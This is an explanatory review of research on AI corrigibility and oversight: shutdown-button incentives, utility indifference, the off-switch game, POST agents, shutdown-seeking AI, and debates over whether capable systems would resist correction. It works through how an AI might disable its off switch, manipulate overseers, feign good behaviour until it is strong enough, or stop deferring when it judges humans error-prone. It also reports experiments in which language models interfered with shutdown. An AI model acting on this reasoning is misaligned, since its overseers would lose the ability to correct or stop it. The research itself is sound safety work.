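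Human scientists make correlated mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the ether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues reply that science had time to correct itself, whereas an overconfident safety assessment might lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the error. The force of this reply depends on how much harm the system could do before people noticed and stopped it, which Yampolskiy and LeCun also disagree about.

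They also doubt that existing forms of debate would solve the problem. Debate works best when a judge can check the steps to a conclusion one at a time, as in counting primes. A safety assessment usually weighs many uncertain and overlapping pieces of evidence, and experts would still disagree on some of the smallest questions. They suggest measuring the difficulty by giving non-experts AI help with questions that only experts can answer, then having experts grade the results. Researchers could learn a lot from such tests about helping people reach expert level, but less about judging work that no expert can grade.

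Engineers trust a measuring instrument because they have compared it with another, and that sequence of comparisons ends in a standard they can check directly. People would have more reason to trust a chain of AI checkers if they could test each checker against something outside the chain, such as a formal proof or a fault planted to see whether the checker finds it. But planted faults test only for the kinds of fault that people can think of, and there may be no outside standard for the judgements that matter most.

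### Contesting a decision that nobody can follow

People already live with many decisions they could not have made themselves. Patients rarely understand the details of an operation, and few voters could set an interest rate. If they can reasonably rely on surgeons and central bankers, perhaps they could also rely on a superintelligence. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that this comparison fails because theories of government assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds.

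Rost considers a superintelligence with authority over a limited matter, such as verifying that countries comply with a treaty. It tries to do its job, and people formally keep the right to overrule it. Rost asks whether they could contest its decisions in practice. The political philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree if someone has unchecked power to interfere in their lives, even if that person never uses it. By this standard, people would be unfree if they could not effectively challenge the superintelligence's decisions, even if those decisions were good.

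People can hold experts to account without matching their expertise, as they do with central banks. A bank publishes the minutes of its meetings, its leaders answer questions from legislators, and politicians can eventually replace them. Even if the minutes are uninformative, legislators may still ask tough questions, because they have their own economists and anyone can see whether inflation has stayed near its target. Rost argues that these checks would all weaken together if applied to a superintelligence, because people could not evaluate its explanations, might not know when to sanction it, and might be unable to make the sanctions work.

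This conclusion follows partly from the definitions. Rost calls a difference in ability "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough for the usual checks to work, so the checks fail by definition. Rost answers a similar charge of circularity by noting that the same framework gives varied results for existing institutions, such as central banks and the European Commission. Those results show that some arrangements can pass, but not that every superintelligence would fail.

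People may be unable to judge reasoning because it is hidden from them or because they cannot follow it. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computer program's estimate of whether an offender would commit another crime, but not to let it determine the sentence. The program, called COMPAS, was a fairly simple statistical model, and people could not inspect it because its developer claimed it as a trade secret, an obstacle that disclosure would have removed. Rost expects a superintelligence's reasoning to be different, because its advantage would come from thinking in ways that people cannot. But its advantage might instead come from speed, or from finding answers that are easy to check, as Cole's factors were. Rost accepts that justifying decisions to the public would be much easier if the reasoning turned out to be merely hidden.

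Relying on an AI system is like relying on a human expert in some cases. People don't need to follow a surgeon's reasoning if they can compare the results of thousands of operations, and they could judge an AI system that diagnoses a common disease in the same way. The comparison is much weaker for an economic plan, which a country tries only once, and weaker still if the system can influence the statistics people use to judge it.

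Experts also check one another. A defendant who can't understand a forensic report can hire another scientist to challenge it, and the jury may be able to tell which scientist has the better answer on a particular point. Debate between AI systems would work similarly, and Rost allows that several superintelligences checking one another might avoid some of the problems of having only one. But the defendant's scientist has different training from the first and a reason to find any mistakes, while two copies of the same model may have neither, even if their developers assign them to opposite sides.

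## Whether a more capable system would accept correction

Spotting a mistake helps only if someone can then correct it, and a capable system might be able to prevent that. A system is *corrigible* if it is disposed to let its overseers correct it, change its goals or switch it off. Corrigibility matters when a system could disable its off switch, deceive the person in charge of the switch or start a copy of itself somewhere else. Such a system would often have a reason to do these things, because it will usually achieve more of its present goal if it keeps running and keeps that goal.

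### What corrigibility requires

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out at least four things that a corrigible system does:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least reports the fault.
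4. It preserves their ability to correct it as it changes, and builds other systems only if those are corrigible too.

Stopping on command is therefore not enough. A system that always obeyed the stop button but persuaded its operators never to press it would meet only part of the first condition and fail the second.

Soares and colleagues would rather build a system that has no incentive to resist correction than penalise a system for deceiving people. They think that if a system had a reason to deceive its programmers, a penalty would only encourage it to look for ways of influencing them that the penalty's definition of deception did not cover. They compare adding the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

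### Choosing a reward for shutting down

Soares and colleagues study a simple version of the problem, in which a system has a shutdown button. The system acts once, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the system acts again. It values its ordinary work unless the button is pressed, in which case it values shutting down. It is difficult to decide how much value it should place on shutting down.

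Suppose the work is worth 100 if the system stays on, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. By giving up 5 units of that work, the system can reduce the chance of a press to 10% or increase it to 90%. Its expected reward is then:

| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press unlikely | Make a press likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | **60** | 87.5 | 27.5 |
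| 100 | **100** | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| 200 | **150** | 105.5 | 189.5 |

If pressing the button earns the system a reward of 20, the system does best by preventing a press. If the reward is 200, it does best by getting the button pressed, and if it couldn't reach the button itself, it might do something harmful to frighten the programmers into pressing it. It leaves the button alone only if the reward is close to 100, about what its work is worth. Even then, good luck that raised the value of its work to 500 would give it a reason to prevent a press.

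*Utility indifference*, which Soares and colleagues adapt from a technique by their co-author Stuart Armstrong, keeps adjusting the reward so that the two cases stay equal. If *N* is the value of normal work and *S* the value of shutting down, the system receives this correction when someone presses the button:

correction = E[*N* | no press] − E[*S* | press].

With a shutdown reward of 20, the correction in the example is 100 − 20 = 80. The system's expected reward is then 100 whether or not someone presses the button, so it will not give up any work to make a press more or less likely. It still shuts down when someone presses the button, because the correction is fixed by then and shutting down earns the most reward it can still get.

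This solves the problem in the table but leaves others. For example, a system writing software for the bulldozers on a building site could spend an extra minute making them stop when someone presses the button. It wouldn't do so, because if runaway bulldozers would make a shutdown worse, the correction would rise to compensate and the system would lose nothing. Utility indifference therefore fails the condition about building other systems.

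The system also has an incentive to have the button pressed whenever it gets bad news. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Before the toss, it judges each option by the payoff it expects if the button isn't pressed, which is normally 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected payoff given no press would be 10. The system would therefore build the arm, even though the arm can't affect how the coin lands.

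Shutting down is also hard to define for a system that is halfway through constructing a building. If it stops at once, it may drop a load on somebody, but if it first makes the site safe, parts of it have to stay on for days. Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was unsolved. A decade later, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) claims to meet versions of their conditions exactly in a one-round game. For systems that create other systems, it gives an upper bound on the probability of a violation. The bound depends on how accurately the system has learned its values and how well it plans, so developers would still need a way to measure both in a real system.

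### A reason to leave the switch alone

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) try to give a system an incentive to keep its off switch working. Their robot's goal is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it is uncertain what those are. It can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose an action has an 80% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Switching off is worth 0. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is

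0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.

If it defers to an overseer who never errs, she allows the good action and stops the bad one:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

The robot gains 4 by deferring because the overseer knows something it doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational overseer never makes such a robot worse off, and makes it better off whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

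Real overseers make mistakes. If she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.8 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.2 × *e* × (−20) = 8 − 12*e*.

If the human errs 10% of the time, deferring to her earns the robot an average of 6.8, which is more than the 4 it can get by acting alone, so it should still defer. At an error rate of 40%, the average falls to 3.2. The robot stops deferring once she errs more than a third of the time.

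So an overseer who understands less gives the system less reason to defer. Growing capability weakens that reason further, because people find the system's proposals harder to judge, which raises *e*, and the system becomes more confident in its own judgement. If it were 95% confident that the action was good, acting at once would be worth 8.5 and deferring would be worth 9.5 − 10.5*e*, so it would act alone if the error rate were above about 9.5%.

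An overly cautious overseer has a similar effect. If the overseer in the original example stopped every bad action but also blocked 60% of the good ones, deferring would be worth only 3.2. An overseer of a superintelligence might well be that cautious, and with good reason.

Sometimes a machine should not defer to the person using it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. In their model of human error, people are less likely to choose wrongly when more is at stake. That would make deference more attractive for grave decisions, but the assumption does not fit cases such as a ten-year economic plan, which is both important and hard to judge.

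Designers could instead make the robot less certain than the evidence warrants. This gives it more reason to defer but makes it less useful, because it can no longer tell which actions are worth proposing. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same need for balance.

The result also depends on where the robot can get information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot could learn what people want in some other way, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that an AI system might not value learning, or might doubt that deferring would teach it people's actual preferences. Overseers also cannot fix the problem simply by sharing more information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) examines cases where the human and the AI each know things the other does not,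 and finds that telling either of them more can make the AI defer more or less.

### What the game assumes

The off-switch game's biggest assumption is that the system already cares about the overseer's real preferences. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that nobody yet knows how to ensure this. A system that cared only about paperclips would learn from the overseer's decision what she wanted, but this would matter to it only if it helped predict the number of paperclips. The game therefore explains why a system with roughly the right aim might stay correctable, but it is much less reassuring about a system with the wrong one.

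Uncertainty does not remove this problem if the system is uncertain about the wrong thing. Soares and colleagues imagine programmers who tell a system to maximise people's inner satisfaction and let it find out what produces satisfaction. The system might study whether opiates or stimulants work better. But if the programmers tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people, it would resist, because it was never uncertain whether satisfaction was the right aim. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Ryan Carey showing that a system designed to learn people's preferences can still resist correction if it starts with mistaken assumptions about their values or how rationally they choose.

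Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind the off-switch game, has argued more generally that machines should pursue our objectives while remaining uncertain what they are. The philosophers Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, object that this uncertainty looks ad hoc. They want machines to consider which ends are good, since people sometimes want things that aren't good. They think this would explain why an intelligent machine should be uncertain. But such a machine might also be less willing to accept correction. If it concluded that its overseers' ends were bad, it would have a reason to refuse their corrections, and they might be unable to tell whether it was right.

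### An agent with no preference about how long it runs

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, looks for an agent that would accept shutdown even if its other goals were wrong. The agent should shut down when someone presses a button, not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. He proves that agents satisfying some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when they must give something up to do so. An earlier abstract of the paper adds that more patient agents will give up more.

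One of the usual conditions is that preferences are *complete*. If an agent with complete preferences doesn't prefer either of two options, it values them exactly equally, so even a slight improvement to one will make the agent prefer it. That is why the shutdown reward in the earlier table had to be so precise.

People's preferences often seem incomplete. Someone who can't choose between becoming a nurse and becoming a musician will probably still be unable to choose if nursing pays £50 more a year. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes giving AI systems incomplete preferences by training them to prefer one course of events to another only if they run for the same length of time in both. He calls this *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST.

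Suppose an agent that wants to make paperclips can either get straight to work or first disable its shutdown button:

| Plan | Paperclips if it runs for 1 day | Paperclips if it runs for 10 days | Chance of running for 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 10 | 100 | 50% |
| Disable the button, then work | 8 | 98 | 95% |

An ordinary maximiser would expect 55 paperclips from working and 93.5 from disabling the button first, so it would disable the button. Thornley's agent would compare the two options separately for each length of time. Working yields 10 paperclips rather than 8 in one case and 100 rather than 98 in the other, so it would work. Thornley argues that, under some further conditions, the agent behaves as if it were certain that it could not affect when it shuts down. The proposal's main attraction is that it doesn't require the agent to share our values; the one in this example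 cares only about paperclips.

Developers could train such an agent by reducing its reward when it repeatedly chooses courses of the same length, so that it learns to vary the length. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, on agents trained by reinforcement learning and on language models. In simple coin-collecting games on a grid, the trained agents learned to choose shorter and longer games almost equally often, and to collect nearly as many coins as they could in the time available.

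The main objection to making a system neutral about how long it runs is that it sometimes should try to keep running. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a grid game that lasts two moves unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. The longer game lets the agent collect more coins, but a neutral agent chooses it only half the time, however many coins it could collect. Outside a game, a neutral system might not replace its own failing power supply, even if a city's water depended on the system. Thorstad calls this loss of performance a high *safety tax*.

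How much this matters depends on how likely the other safeguards are to fail. Thornley presents POST as a third line of defence, behind training systems to do what people want and training them to be averse to resisting shutdown. People often take precautions they hope not to need, but a company might decline to use POST if its competitors didn't. *Corrigibility Transformation* raises a separate safety concern. A POST agent evaluates each possible running time as if it were going to occur, so it might plan carefully for what to do after a failed shutdown command, even if the chance of failure were tiny.

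The two approaches may be compatible. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a game in which a machine assists a person, as the off-switch game does, but argues that the machine needs incomplete preferences as well as uncertainty. Developers would still have to give the machine the goal of assisting.

### An agent that wants only to shut down

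In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose giving a system one final goal, to be shut down. People would put obstacles in its way and remove them in exchange for work. For example, they could lock the shutdown button in a safe that the system could open only by breaking its codes, and offer to open the safe once the system finished a task. If the system learned to hack, it would use the skill to open the safe rather than to attack anyone.

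The goal would therefore act as a *tripwire*, shutting the system down when it developed a dangerous ability. Once shut down, the system also could not do anything more to make sure it had succeeded. By contrast, a system with the goal of making at least a thousand paperclips might make a million in case it had miscounted.

The main objection, which Soares and colleagues had already identified, is that a system whose goal is to be shut down might manipulate people into doing it. If its job were to draw cute animals, it might draw disturbing ones until its users gave up. Goldstein and Robinson reply that the designers could then switch it off and improve the next version. The designers could also make shutdown slow after bad behaviour, by cutting the system's computing power until it could barely function, so that doing its job would get it shut down sooner.

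This is a good answer when the worst the system does is draw disturbing pictures, but a much weaker one if its first attempt at manipulation is an attack on a power grid. Goldstein and Robinson accept that it might be impossible to design suitable obstacles for a superintelligence, though they think this would be hard to prove. They also mention that a system that identified with all its copies might try to destroy the world to make sure every copy had stopped.

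Usefulness is another problem. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) notes that an agent that seeks to shut itself down is fairly safe but will do so instead of its work. Goldstein and Robinson suggest using such agents mainly during development, to test a company's process for building its systems, and then giving later systems more useful goals. This would provide "many chances to build AGI", but the later systems would lack the tripwire. A shutdown-seeking system also would not be fully corrigible, because it might resist anyone who tried to change its goal.

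Other researchers want to make corrigibility itself the goal. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) proposes this for the kind of large model that chatbots use. The model would prefer actions that are visible, easy to understand and easy to reverse. Suppose it finds a refrigerator door open and doesn't know whether the owner wants it that way. It can close the door, because an owner who wanted the food to warm up can easily open it again. This rule would give much less guidance if every available action were irreversible.

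### The case for expecting failure

A corrigible superintelligence would accept limits that it was able to overcome. Rost thinks this could happen if the system really valued accepting them, which would require solving the problem of giving it the right values. The alternatives are an architecture that no system could get around, however intelligent, which nobody has demonstrated, or a system too weak to escape, which would not be a superintelligence in the relevant sense. Rost leaves open the possibility that a system might decide to accept correction because it needed people's trust, though that reason would last only as long as their trust was useful to it.

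Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who helped write the original work on corrigibility, think developers are nowhere near success. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers grow AI systems through training rather than designing them, and so cannot choose what the systems end up wanting. They compare this to evolution, which favoured people who liked energy-rich food. People ended up liking sweetness, and now make sweeteners with almost no energy. An AI system trained to please its users might similarly end up wanting something that resembles pleasing them during training but looks very different once it has more options.

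They also argue that developers have only one chance. Developers can find a system's faults and retrain it while it is too weak to escape, but not once it is strong enough to defeat everyone. Their methods therefore have to work the first time they use them on such a system, even though they can only have tested them on weaker ones. A system that understood this might behave well only until it no longer needed to, so good behaviour in the tests would not show what it would do afterwards.

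The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where both of them work, reaches the same conclusion. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that a superintelligence would very likely pursue the wrong goals, that this would be lethal, and that with anything like current methods "the expected outcome is human extinction". It also argues that governments could prevent this if they responded aggressively enough.

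### The case for training and testing

Others expect developers to be able to train and check corrigibility as systems improve. *The Veto Variable* attributes one version of this view to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. If training rewards deference and penalises attempts to avoid shutdown, corrigibility could be a *stable attractor*, meaning a roughly corrigible system would tend to become more so. A system that wants people to be able to correct it has a reason to help them find its remaining faults.

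Thorstad thinks the arguments for expecting resistance need much stronger assumptions than their supporters have defended. He compares the agent in Thornley's theorem to his dog, which would like to eat something disgusting from the pavement but drops it when told to. The theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone asks it to stop. A request gives it new information, since people who urgently ask a system to shut down probably know of some danger. The system may also care about respecting their wishes. Nobody can train a system to do exactly what people want every time, but Thorstad thinks this falls far short of showing that a system would cause a catastrophe after people have emphatically warned it.

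This is a fair criticism of using the theorem as a prediction. But both of Thorstad's reasons for complying assume that the system cares at least somewhat about what people want or what happens to them, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training would make it care. Dogs are also a favourable comparison, because people have bred them for thousands of years and can usually overpower one that misbehaves.

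Researchers also disagree about whether good behaviour in training would carry over to new situations. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar proved a theorem about an agent that reaches a situation it never met in training, where it can shut down or continue in various ways. They assumed the agent was equally likely to have learned any set of rewards that would have led to the best behaviour in training. If the agent cares enough about the future, swapping two rewards can turn each set that favours shutting down into one that favours continuing. When there are many ways to continue, most of the possible sets favour continuing.

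Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. If it were true, a model that had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would have at most an even chance of not stealing an unattended albino snake. Real models learn general concepts such as theft, and usually apply them to new cases. He is right that training teaches more than the theorem allows. But if disobedience always fails in training, the training data fit both "honour requests to shut down" and "honour them when disobedience would fail". Nobody can safely test which rule a superintelligence has learned by letting it disobey successfully.

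In some experiments, language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, but researchers disagree about whether this was caused by a drive to keep running or by unclear instructions.

The dispute about having one chance therefore depends partly on how gradually systems improve, as did the disagreement between Yampolskiy and LeCun. Even if progress were gradual, some system would be the first that could win against people. But people would have more evidence by then, and perhaps better defences, unless earlier systems had hidden their intentions well.

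### Whether a machine would want to dominate

Yann LeCun thinks people wrongly attribute their own ambitions to machines. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in their 2019 essay *Don't Fear the Terminator* that humans have a drive for power because they evolved as social animals competing to survive. They argued that AI systems, which did not evolve this way, would want to dominate only if people built in such a drive. LeCun has also proposed designing systems so that they can only pursue the objectives people give them, within built-in guardrails.

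LeCun is right that intelligence and ambition are different, and many brilliant people have no wish to rule anyone. But the argument from instrumental convergence doesn't assume a wish to dominate. In Russell's example, a robot sent to fetch coffee has no survival instinct but still has a reason to avoid shutdown, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The guardrails might remove this reason if engineers could specify them well enough and the system could not get around them. Both conditions closely resemble those that Soares and colleagues tried and failed to meet in their model.

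MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, as saying in 2024 that he put the existential risk from AI above 50%. In 2025 he suggested that people should stop trying to stay in charge of more intelligent machines and instead make the machines care about them. His model is a mother and her baby, the only familiar case he sees of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. The mother responds to the baby's cries because evolution gave her instincts to care for it. He thinks a superintelligence with similar instincts would not want to lose them, just as most mothers would not want to stop caring about their children.

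Hinton's comparison shows that a stronger being can care for a weaker one, but not how to train a machine to do so. A system might also acquire a slightly wrong version of care and protect it as firmly as it would the right one. Even if the training worked, care would not make the machine accept correction. A good mother feeds a crying baby, but she doesn't let a toddler refuse a vaccination or switch off the car on the motorway. Likewise, in the off-switch game, a system that cared about people would have less reason to obey them the worse they were at judging its decisions. People might be safe and well looked after, but they could no longer overrule the system.
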